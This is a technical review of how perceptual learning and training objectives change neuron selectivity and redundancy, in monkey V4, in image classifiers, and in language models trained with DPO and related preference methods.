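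Two monkeys each learned two tasks, which gave four learning periods. In one task they had to tell horizontal from vertical, and in the other they had to tell the two diagonals apart. The patterns were noisy and changed throughout each 1.6-second trial, so the orientations were hard to make out even though they were 90° apart. Implanted electrodes recorded an average of 34 units per session in one monkey and 83 in the other, where a unit was a single neuron or a small cluster of neurons.

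Liu and colleagues measured redundancy by calculating linear Fisher information twice, first from the responses as recorded and then after shuffling the trials separately for each neuron. Shuffling removes the noise correlations but leaves each neuron's average response and variance unchanged. The shuffled value is the total information the neurons would provide if none of their information overlapped. Redundancy is the shuffled value minus the value from the recorded responses.

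For example, if two neurons each carry 0.1 units of information and their noise is independent, the shuffled and real values are both 0.2 and the redundancy is 0. Suppose training doubles each neuron's information to 0.2 but raises the correlation between them to 0.33. The shuffled value is now 0.4 and the real value is 0.3. The redundancy has risen to 0.1, a quarter of the shuffled value, but the pair carries 50% more information than before training.

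The V4 recordings changed in much this way. Redundancy started close to zero in all four learning periods and rose in each. It was higher in sessions where the monkey performed better, with rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.74. By the end, roughly half of each neuron's information overlapped with that of other recorded neurons. The shuffled value rose with performance in every period, so individual neurons had become more informative. The real value rose with performance in three of the four periods. The exception was the diagonal task in one monkey. That monkey seems to have looked for one diagonal instead of comparing the two.

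About 40% of units were tuned to the task's orientations both early and late in training, so the gain didn't depend on a large increase in the share of tuned units. Liu and colleagues didn't measure the width of tuning curves, so their results neither support nor rule out sharpening.

### Why redundancy might grow

Liu and colleagues explain their results with a theory called generative inference, which holds that a sensory neuron's response reflects the brain's current belief about the outside world. That belief combines the signal from the eye with expectations from higher areas. As a monkey begins to favour "vertical" during a trial, feedback from areas involved in the decision raises the activity of neurons that prefer vertical lines and lowers the activity of those that prefer horizontal lines. Each neuron's response then reflects some of the evidence from other neurons, which makes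 it more informative on its own. If the early evidence was misleading, the neurons also share the error.

Two other findings fit this explanation. In three of the four learning periods, redundancy in the trained monkeys grew over the course of a trial, as expected if evidence spreads gradually. In the fourth period, it was already high in the first 200 milliseconds, but a finer analysis showed it rising early in the trial.

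Redundancy also depended on what the monkey was doing. At the end of most sessions, the monkeys watched similar patterns without having to judge them. In these trials, redundancy rose with learning in only one of the four periods. Late in training, it was higher during the task than during passive viewing in three of the four, in recordings from the same neurons on the same day. A lasting change in the connections from the eye to V4 should appear in both conditions, so Liu and colleagues favour feedback as the explanation, although they accept that connections within V4 could also spread the information.

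Their simulations of this theory also suggest a limit on what small recordings can show. In a model with 256 neurons, learning slightly reduced the information in the whole population, because feedback can't add information about the stimulus that the eye didn't supply. But learning increased the information in random samples of 32 neurons, and even more in samples of 8. The same could be true of the 29 and 20 channels in the contrast experiment that Cheng and colleagues reanalysed. A gain in so few channels might mean that V4 represents contrast better, or that each channel now carries more of what V4 as a whole already represented.

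### How far the two studies agree

The studies agree that individual neurons became more informative. The lower variance that Cheng and colleagues report would have this effect, provided the neurons' slopes don't also fall. Their main finding doesn't require redundancy to decrease.

The results for noise correlations are also less contradictory than they seem, because the average correlation doesn't reliably indicate redundancy. Suppose two neurons prefer vertical lines and two prefer horizontal ones, with equally steep slopes and equal variances. Before training, the correlation is 0.2 between neurons with the same preference, which harms decoding, and 0.1 between neurons with opposite preferences, which helps it. The average over the six pairs is 0.13, and the two effects cancel, so redundancy is zero. Training changes the correlation between neurons with opposite preferences from 0.1 to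 −0.1. The average drops to 0, but 29% of the neurons' information becomes redundant. The noise now more often raises one group's activity while lowering the other's, as a real change in the stimulus would, so a decoder can't remove it.

In Liu and colleagues' data, the average correlation fell in one learning period, rose in another and didn't change clearly in the other two, while redundancy rose in all four. An experimenter who measured only the average correlation in the period when it fell could have concluded that learning removed harmful noise. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier reports of weaker correlations are compatible with their findings. They add that Sanayei and colleagues' original comparison of real and shuffled information seems to show the same increase in redundancy, although Sanayei and colleagues didn't measure its size and attributed it to the low information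 before training. If Liu and colleagues are right, those V4 recordings contain both weaker average correlations and greater redundancy.

Cheng and colleagues' last step may also show the same effect. They found that the line between the centres of the two clouds rotated during training, and that the clouds then became longer along the new line, which reduced the information. Noise that lines up with the difference between the stimuli makes neurons redundant. But the match is only partial, because the clouds were also partly aligned with the old line before training, when Liu and colleagues found almost no redundancy.

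Timing could explain some of the remaining difference. Cheng and colleagues analysed 100 milliseconds of each response, starting 30 milliseconds after the pattern appeared in one monkey and 130 milliseconds after it in the other. Liu and colleagues counted spikes over 1.6 seconds, which leaves much more time for feedback to arrive. One task also required fine judgements of clear patterns, while the other required coarse judgements of noisy ones.

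The orientation network is harder to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' findings. Its correlations weakened between similar units and strengthened between opposite ones, the reverse of what feedback from a decision should produce. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their networks pass signals only from lower layers to higher ones. Such a network responds to an image in the same way whether or not its answer is used, so it can't reproduce a change that appears mainly while a monkey is doing the task.

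## How the training objective shapes selectivity in image networks

Researchers can easily give two image networks the same visual experience but different goals, which is hard to do with monkeys. They keep the photographs and the architecture fixed and change only the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. If the networks then differ by more than networks from repeated training runs with the same loss, the loss is responsible.

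### Nine losses on the same photographs

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs with nine losses, eight networks for each. The standard loss is softmax cross-entropy. The network gives each of K classes a score z, and for an image of class c the loss is

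loss = −z_c + log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^z_K)

which is small when the score for the right class is well above the rest. The other eight losses modify or replace this formula. Label smoothing, for example, rewards the network for leaving a little probability on every wrong class, and a logit penalty discourages large scores. Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Cosine softmax uses only the angle between a layer's activations and each class's weights, and squared error gives every score a fixed target.

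The researchers then measured class separation in the last hidden layer:

R² = 1 − (average distance within a class) / (average distance between any two images)

The distance here is one minus the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors. If it averages 0.3 within classes and 0.5 overall, R² is 0.4. To test how useful the features were for other tasks, they froze the networks and trained a simple linear classifier on the features for eight new datasets. These are the results for six of the losses and three of the datasets, with accuracy in percent:

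| Loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Food | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0 | 0.349 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Sigmoid | 77.9 | 0.427 | 73.4 | 56.1 | 92.5 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.601 | 68.1 | 48.3 | 92.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

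All eight alternative losses separated the classes more than softmax did, and all but squared error were significantly more accurate on ImageNet. But their features were mostly worse for new tasks. Across the losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93.

Changing the temperature in cosine softmax varies class separation without switching to a different loss. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 increased separation from 0.562 to 0.770 and lowered transfer accuracy on cars from 45.1% to 25.7%, while ImageNet accuracy stayed at 77.6%. Transfer can therefore get worse even when ImageNet accuracy doesn't improve.

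A layer that gives every golden retriever nearly the same activations has discarded differences in pose, colour and background that another task may need. The results on the pets dataset fit this explanation. Of its 37 breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes, and networks with slightly more class separation than softmax networks did slightly better on it.

Class separation describes a whole layer and doesn't change when the activation space is rotated, so it can't show that individual units became more selective. Kornblith and colleagues also measured the share of activations above zero, which is closer to a measure of unit selectivity. In the last hidden layer, this share was 92.8% in networks trained with softmax, but below 25% in those trained with cosine softmax, squared error or a loss that fixes the overall size of the scores. The average unit in these networks therefore fired on less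 than a quarter of the images.

Kornblith and colleagues compared which images each layer represented similarly, and found that the choice of loss made little difference in the first two-thirds of the network and clearly affected only the later layers. Those layers also change a great deal during fine-tuning, which may explain why the loss hardly mattered once the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on a new task. Average accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from 85.1% to 86.4% across the nine losses.

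Later work supports the trade-off but suggests a way to avoid it. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) studied neural collapse, an extreme form of class separation in which all images of a class produce nearly the same activations. In a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, layers with stronger collapse were better at detecting images from unfamiliar classes (a correlation of 0.77) but worse as a basis for learning new classes (−0.60). They then trained networks that kept activations varied in the main layers and collapsed the classes only in an added part near the output. These networks did well at both tasks.

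### Deleting selective units

Morcos and colleagues found little or no evidence that image networks depend more on the units that training makes highly class-selective than on other units. They set one unit's activation to zero at a time and measured how much the network's performance fell. In a small network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the damage from deleting it was 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so deleting selective units tended to do less harm. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, deleting selective units did no more harm than deleting others.

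They also found that batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, made units less selective for single classes, though the units carried more information about the classes as a whole.

Overall accuracy can hide damage to a single class. If deleting a unit lowers accuracy on one class out of a thousand from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy drops by 0.04 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured each class separately and found that some units matter a great deal for a few classes. Deleting random directions in activation space had less concentrated effects, so the specialisation is a property of the individual units. But selectivity is a poor guide to which units matter. A review, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), reports that the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the largest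 accuracy drop for any class has a magnitude of only about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

Deleting units one at a time can also miss a function that several units share. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, therefore deleted whole groups from an AlexNet, such as all the units that preferred faces or all those that preferred scenes. They measured how much accuracy fell on each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The average correlation between the groups' losses was 0.02, so each group contributed to recognising different classes. This is better evidence that selective units have distinct roles, although it concerns broad categories and large groups of units.

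Even a group of selective neurons may not be the one that matters for a particular problem. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) examined how a network reconstructs images corrupted by speckle, the grainy noise typical of radar. Restoring the activations of 36 neurons that responded selectively to the noise did not improve the reconstruction.

### Training for or against selectivity

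Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity directly by adding it to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α · S

S is the class-selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer, then over all layers except the output layer. Training favours selective units when α is positive and unselective units when α is negative, while an α of zero gives ordinary training. Twenty networks were trained at each setting.

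In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, moderately reducing selectivity improved test accuracy. Setting α to −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. Accuracy was worse than with ordinary training only when selectivity fell below about 0.10.

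In two other networks, lowering selectivity did not improve accuracy but did little harm. The researchers could reduce selectivity in a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points. In a VGG16, a fivefold reduction lowered accuracy by half a percentage point.

Raising selectivity did much more harm. In the ResNet18, even the smallest increase tested reduced accuracy, and with α at 5 it fell to about 25%. The other two networks also got worse.

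Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity during training and kept the data, the architecture and the rest of the loss the same, so they could test whether a network needs to develop selective units. A correlation between selectivity and accuracy is weaker evidence because networks that differ in selectivity usually differ in other ways too. Batch normalization, for example, lowers selectivity but also changes how the whole network trains, so any gain in accuracy may have another cause. Deleting a unit is an intervention, but it shows only how a finished network performs without a unit that was present throughout training, not whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place.

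The researchers also tested whether training had satisfied the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to combinations of units. They searched for the weighted combinations with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so selectivity had not simply moved to combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed, perhaps because these layers are so close to the output, which has to separate the classes.

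The added term may still affect accuracy in ways unrelated to selectivity, since many mild constraints reduce overfitting. The index also measures only class selectivity. A unit that responds only to stripes will respond to zebras, tigers and deckchairs, so it scores low. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study by Ukita (2018) in which deleting units with strong orientation tuning did more harm than deleting units with weak tuning. Their own result therefore doesn't imply that narrow tuning for simpler properties is useless.

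The distinction may help explain a later disagreement about robustness. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports a follow-up experiment in which lower class selectivity made networks more robust to natural corruptions of the images. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) found that monosemantic features did better than polysemantic ones on several tests of robustness, including fine-tuning on few examples. These findings are compatible if the helpful features each represent one property that many classes share, such as stripes. The two experiments also used different training methods and tests, so they don't settle whether selectivity makes networks more robust in general.

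### Matching units to concepts

To find out which properties units respond to, researchers need labels for more than the class of each image. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, assembled a set of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers. For each unit, the method marks the places where its activation is in the top 0.5%, then compares them with the places where each concept appears:

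IoU = (area that unit and concept share) / (area that either covers)

A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if this score is above 0.04, which is a lenient standard. For example, if a unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 3,000, and 200 pixels belong to both, the score is 200 / 3,800, or 0.053. The unit counts as a lamp detector even though 80% of the pixels it marks aren't lamps. The method also can't show whether a unit has become narrower in the sense of firing less often, because it marks the top 0.5% of activations for every unit.

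A layer's score is the number of different concepts that its units detect. Zhou and colleagues showed that this number depends on how features align with individual units. When they randomly rotated the activations in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet, the number of concepts fell by 80%. The rotation removed no information, and after they retrained the later layers, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotated activations and 51.9% with the original. Batch normalization also reduced the number of concepts considerably, and they suggest that it makes such rotations easier during training.

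They then compared AlexNets trained with and without labels. Self-supervised training replaces human labels with a task made from the images themselves, such as restoring colour to a grey photograph or putting shuffled pieces back in order. Training on labelled scenes produced the most detectors. The self-supervised networks had many units for textures but relatively few for objects. The types of detectors also varied with the task. For example, the network that learned to add colour had almost no colour detectors, presumably because all its input images were grey.

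Newer self-supervised methods can produce category-selective units without labels. Prince and colleagues trained their AlexNet to produce similar outputs for altered versions of the same image. In one late layer, 35.7% of units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 14.6% in an untrained network, where the preferences were weaker and did not carry over to new images. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* (Janini and Cichy, 2026) examined eight self-supervised ResNet-50s. In the final stage, an average of 3.6% of units preferred faces and 3.2% preferred scenes. These preferences held up on two further sets of images, but those of units in earlier layers did not. The percentages in the two studies aren't comparable because the networks and the tests for selectivity differed.

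### Fine-tuning from objects to scenes and back

In the experiment closest to fine-tuning a language model, Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained to classify ImageNet objects and fine-tuned it to classify scenes. They also fine-tuned a scene-trained AlexNet to classify objects. In both, they tracked the 256 units of the last convolutional layer.

About half of the units kept their concept, 139 when training switched from objects to scenes and 135 when it switched from scenes to objects. In the first case, a unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls, and two other dog units came to detect horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures. In the second, several units became dog detectors, as one would expect given ImageNet's many dog breeds. Some units changed labels several times before settling.

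The new concept usually resembled the old one. Of the 117 units that changed concept during fine-tuning from objects to scenes, 47 switched to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture, 18 to one with a similar colour and 13 to a similar type of object. Only 8 had no clear connection to their earlier concept. Fine-tuning seems to have adapted existing features more often than it replaced them.

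These results show that what units prefer changed, as in Ren and colleagues' cats, but don't indicate any general narrowing. The number of object detectors fell and then rose in the network that learned scenes, and slowly declined in the one that learned objects. A new label can also exaggerate how much a unit has changed. If a unit scores 0.06 for "dog" and 0.05 for "horse", a slight shift in its responses can change its label from "dog" to "horse".

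### Supervised, self-supervised and image-text training

Recent comparisons often use sparse autoencoders instead of single units. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) criticise Network Dissection for testing only single units and only the concepts in its own vocabulary. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each of six vision transformers and asked people to interpret the features. Two of the transformers had learned from labels, two (DINOv2 and DINOv3) were self-supervised, and two (CLIP and SigLIP) had learned to match images with text.

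Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature, with the active regions marked, then clicked where they expected it to fire in a new image. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the larger supervised network scored 86. CLIP and DINOv3 scored just under 80, and SigLIP and DINOv2 about 71. People's verbal descriptions of the features also agreed most for the larger supervised network. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

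The older finding that training with labels gives more interpretable features also holds with a method that avoids the problem of polysemantic units. But this comparison doesn't isolate the objective as well as Kornblith and colleagues' did, because the self-supervised and image-text networks were trained on different and much larger collections of images. The autoencoders and the test also used ImageNet photographs, which may favour networks trained to classify ImageNet images.

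The best predictor of the scores was how tightly a feature's activation was concentrated within an image, with a correlation of 0.91 across the six networks. A feature can be spatially selective in this way and still respond to many different things. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored well above DINOv2. ImageNet accuracy did not significantly predict the scores, though six networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

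Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in the test used by *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), in which people chose which of two images would activate a unit. When they replaced the helpful example images with nearly uninformative ones, people should have scored 50%. Instead, people scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently by ruling out the wrong answer. The ResNet's original score was slightly higher, at 83% compared with 80% for the transformer, but it was only 23 points above its own baseline, while the transformer's was 26.4 points above.

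Automatic scores have a similar problem. The monosemanticity score rates a feature by the similarity of the images that activate it, measured with an image network called the encoder. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied it to features from DINOv2 and VideoMAE, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of videos. With each network as its own encoder, VideoMAE scored about 0.97 and DINOv2 between 0.32 and 0.37. With CLIP as the encoder, both scored between 0.67 and 0.68. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) also found that the score depends strongly on the encoder.

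Comparisons within one network are safer than comparisons between networks. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared autoencoders of different sizes and sparsity levels on the same network, and the patterns were very similar for DINOv2 and CLIP.

*Sparse CLIP* (2026) builds sparsity into the image-text training objective and reports accuracy competitive with ordinary CLIP. Its features were more interpretable than those from existing CLIP autoencoders, as measured by the similarity of the images that activate each feature. This is consistent with Leavitt and Morcos, because sparse features need not correspond to classes. Even in their networks with artificially high class selectivity, most units fired on at least 80% of images.

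Selectivity can also rise in one group of units and fall in another. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for "Rosetta neurons", units whose activations match those of a unit in an independently trained network. In image networks trained with several different objectives, the number of Rosetta neurons grew as the number of units raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a network with ten times as many units has only about four times as many Rosetta neurons.

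In larger versions of CLIP, more of the Rosetta neurons (units that different networks share) appeared to represent a single visual feature, while fewer of the other units did. Dravid and colleagues treat this result as indirect evidence because it relies on a language model's assessment of each unit's top 20 images. If the result is right, the average selectivity of all units could fall as networks grow, even while the shared units become more selective.

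## Preference training in language models: DPO and five other methods

Changing the loss alters the later layers of an image network. Preference training also changes the loss, but it starts from a language model that has already learned its features. It could make those features more or less selective, or leave them as they are and change how the model uses them. Most of the evidence concerns direct preference optimization (DPO).

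### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, work with pairs of answers to the same prompt x, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). They give each answer an implicit reward:

r(y) = β · log( p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) )

Here p is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer. A frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, supplies p_ref. The reward is positive if training has made the answer more likely, and the constant β sets how strongly the objective holds the model near its reference. The loss for one pair is

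loss = −log σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Each training step changes the model's parameters in proportion to

β · σ( r(y⁻) − r(y⁺) ) · ( ∇log p(y⁺ | x) − ∇log p(y⁻ | x) )

The last bracket makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. The factor before it gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so both rewards are 0 and the factor is 0.5. If the rewards later reach 1 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one, the factor falls to 0.12 and the pair has little further influence.

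The loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards. With β at 0.1, the gap reaches 2 if the log-probability of the preferred answer rises by 10 and that of the rejected answer falls by 10. It also reaches 2 if the preferred answer's falls by 5 and the rejected answer's falls by 25, so the loss can improve while the preferred answer becomes less likely.

The loss contains no activations, so it does not require units to become narrower or broader.

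DPO tends to make sparse changes to a model's parameters, which is different from making its features sparse. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, calculated the bracketed term above for individual pairs, which gives one number per parameter. In models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, over 90% of these numbers were close to zero. They suggest that the contributions of words shared by both answers largely cancel. They also found that the weight given to pairs during training shifted toward a few hard ones. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the top tenth of pairs held about 11% of the total weight at first and 40–44% after 1,000 passes through the data.

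A sparse change to the weights can make a unit more or less selective. For example, raising a single parameter, the unit's bias, makes the unit fire on more inputs, and lowering it makes the unit fire on fewer.

### The claim that DPO makes units monosemantic

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* that DPO makes a model's units more monosemantic. Earlier work had suggested that models improve as their units become less monosemantic. Yan and colleagues found no consistent relationship between monosemanticity and model size, so they compared each model before and after DPO.

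Identifying the concepts that every unit responds to takes too much labour in a large model, so the study used two proxies. The first, which Gurnee and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies to the units in GPT-2's MLP layers, which process each word's activations separately. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, w · x + b, then lets positive values through and almost blocks negative ones. The proxy is the length of w multiplied by the bias b.

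Its justification comes from a toy model in which n features never occur together and their directions are evenly spaced around a circle. In that model,

‖w‖ · b = cos(2π/n) / (cos(2π/n) − 1)

The product is 0.33 for three features, 0 for four, −1 for six and −2.4 for eight. As the directions get closer together, each feature interferes more with its neighbours, and suppressing this takes a more negative bias. Yan and colleagues therefore treat a higher product as a sign of greater monosemanticity. After DPO, the product rose in the earlier layers of three GPT-2 models and declined in the later layers. They attribute the decline to the more complex, polysemantic information near the output.

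Outside the toy model, this proxy can rise by the same amount whether a unit becomes more or less selective. Suppose w has length 1 and b is −2. The product is then −2, and the unit fires when the input's component along w exceeds 2. If training raises b to −1.5, the product rises to −1.5 and the threshold drops to 1.5, so the unit fires on more inputs. If training instead shortens w to 0.75, the product also rises to −1.5, but the threshold rises to 2.67, so the unit fires on fewer inputs.

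The GPT-2 result also comes from only the top 100 dimensions of the input weights, which Yan and colleagues selected because DPO barely changes most parameters. By comparison, each MLP layer in GPT-2 medium has 4,096 units. This selection probably favours the dimensions that changed most, so the result is weak evidence about a typical unit.

### Decorrelation and selectivity

Llama models have no bias terms, so Yan and colleagues needed another proxy for Llama-2-7B. They chose decorrelation, which is one minus the cosine similarity between the activations for two different inputs:

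decorrelation = 1 − (z₁ · z₂) / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖)

They measured it on 1,000 texts from each of three datasets, covering toxic language, reframing negative thoughts, and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Decorrelation was higher after DPO, though it dropped off in the later layers. During training on the toxicity data, it rose quickly and then declined, which they attribute to overfitting.

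Decorrelation shows that the model represents different texts less alike, but not that each unit responds to one concept. Here are two invented layers with two units each:

| | Legal text | Recipes | Decorrelation | What each unit responds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | One kind of text |
| Layer B | (0.7, 0.7) | (−0.7, 0.7) | 1 | Both kinds of text |

Layer B is layer A after a rotation, which leaves the similarity between activations unchanged. Similarly, when Zhou and colleagues rotated an image network's activations, most of the concept detectors disappeared but no information was lost.

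The quantity that Yan and colleagues measured can be positive or negative, so a decorrelation of 1 does not imply that no unit responded to both texts, as it would if activations were never negative. In a Llama model, a unit's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate that can silence the unit. They treated the gate as a scaling factor and measured only the other number, so their proxy leaves out much of what determines whether a unit fires.

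Adding the same offset to every input's activations can also change decorrelation. If two texts produce activations of (3, 1) and (1, 3), their cosine similarity is 0.6 and their decorrelation is 0.4. Subtracting 1 from every activation gives (2, 0) and (0, 2), and decorrelation rises to 1. Each unit's responses to the two texts still differ by 2, so neither unit separates them any better.

Yan and colleagues also added a penalty on correlated activations to the DPO loss, with a weight of 0.0001, and called the method DecPO. DecPO kept decorrelation higher late in training. They tested three Llama models on the three datasets, with GPT-3.5 judging the answers, and DecPO scored higher than plain DPO in all nine cases. On toxicity, for example, the base Llama-2-7B's score rose from 44 to 56.

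These gains are evidence that the penalty improves DPO, but they are weaker evidence that monosemantic units caused the improvement. Yan and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty, which encourages sparsity more directly by pushing activations towards zero, but it beat plain DPO in only five of the nine cases. DecPO may help by keeping the model's representations varied, as they also suggest, without making any unit more selective.

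### How DPO reduces toxicity

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied particular MLP units to see how DPO makes GPT-2 medium less toxic. Each unit has a key vector, which determines what inputs activate it, and a value vector, which it adds to the model's running state when it is active. To find the value vectors that promote toxic language, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the last layer's activations for 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. They then chose the 128 value vectors most similar to the classifier's direction. Many of these made insults or swear words more likely. Subtracting one of these vectors from the original model's final activations lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

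They then applied DPO, using pairs of continuations of the same sentence, one toxic and one non-toxic. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs, and the toxicity score fell to 0.208. Yet the weights hardly changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the old and new versions throughout the model, including for the toxic units.

The toxic units were still there, but they fired less. Small changes across earlier layers had added up to an offset that moved the model's running state away from the inputs that activate them. Suppose a toxic unit's input is 2 for a hostile sentence, 0.5 for a mildly rude one and −1 for a recipe. An offset that lowers all three by 1.5 leaves 0.5, −1 and −2.5. The unit now responds only to the hostile sentence, and weakly, even though its weights haven't changed.

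Much of the offset came from units that were inactive on these prompts. GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive unit a slightly negative value instead of zero. If DPO changes such a unit's value vector by −0.02 in some direction and its activation is −0.1, the unit contributes +0.002 in that direction. The contribution from one unit is negligible, but each layer has thousands of units, and their contributions add up.

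Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven of the toxic units by 10 to confirm that the units still worked. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, about where it had started. DPO had therefore bypassed the capacity for toxic output without removing it.

If selectivity is measured by how often a unit fires, an offset like this can make a unit more selective. But Lee and colleagues recorded activations only on 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, so they did not measure the range of inputs to which the units respond. They also averaged the activations over 20 tokens (words or parts of words) that each model wrote itself. The DPO model wrote milder text, so its units received different inputs, which may explain part of the drop in activation.

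Lee and colleagues found that subtracting toxic vectors from the original model greatly reduced toxicity. Yan and colleagues cite this work as support for greater monosemanticity, but they incorrectly report that the subtraction reduced toxicity in the DPO model and had much less effect in the standard one.

### Small shifts across many units

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later confirmed that DPO makes distributed changes, but found a much smaller role for the toxic units. They trained GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B with DPO. In each original model, they then set the activations of the 256 most toxic units to their average values in the DPO model. In GPT-2, this lowered the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.465, while DPO lowered it to 0.210, so the toxic units accounted for 24% of DPO's effect. In the other models, they accounted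 for 2.5% to 16.5%.

The rest came from small shifts in units throughout the MLP layers. Between 52% and 58% of units contributed less to the toxic direction after DPO, and the others contributed more, so the overall reduction was the difference between two large opposing sums. Units whose value vectors point towards toxicity tended to become less active, and those whose vectors point away from it more active. When Yang and colleagues copied the average activations of all the units that reduced toxicity, the score fell further than under DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as far in the other two models.

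This result suggests that DPO can reduce toxicity without making units more selective. The copied activations were averages over all the prompts, so each of these units had the same activation whatever the input and therefore no selectivity. Toxicity still fell about as much as with DPO. However, replacing a unit's varying response with a constant may lower toxicity for other reasons, and the intervention also slightly worsened a measure of general language quality in all four models.

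In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) copied the activations of whole layers between Llama-3.2-1B and a preference-trained version of it. The middle layers had the most influence on whether the model favoured preferred answers, and the change lay in only a few directions. This is compatible with an offset, but a small group of altered features could also produce a change in a few directions.

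*Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised and DPO versions of Llama-3-8B on questions where a supplied document contradicts what the model learned in pretraining. The researchers removed the output of one attention layer at a time (attention layers pass information between words) and measured how much this changed the model's preference for the document's answer. DPO changed the layers' effects considerably, and in 8 of 32 layers the average effect switched between raising and lowering this preference. After DPO, 11 layers still lowered it on average. The experiment measured each layer's effect on the output, which could reverse even if the layer's units responded to the same inputs as before.

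### Six training methods compared

The broadest comparison comes from Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B with six methods, using versions of UltraFeedback, a large collection of rated answers:

| Method | How it learns from preferences |
|---|---|
| PPO | Reinforcement learning with scores for the model's own answers |
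| GRPO | Reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's answers to one prompt |
| DPO | Raises preferred answers over rejected ones, relative to a reference model |
| SimPO | Works like DPO but uses the average log-probability per token and no reference model |
| ORPO | Adds a penalty based on the odds of the two answers to supervised fine-tuning |
| KTO | Learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable |

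Sinha and colleagues started from three instruction-tuned models, so their results don't show how preference training changes a base model. They trained only small additions to the attention layers and kept the MLP weights fixed.

To measure how clearly a model represents preferences, they took its activations at the last token of a preferred and a rejected answer and subtracted one from the other. A probe, in this case a linear classifier, then had to work out the order of subtraction. They trained a separate probe at every layer and reported the best. These are the accuracies in percent:

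| Model | Before | PPO | SimPO | DPO | ORPO | GRPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.9 | 81.8 | 92.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.4 | 84.7 | 84.6 | 80.3 | 78.6 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
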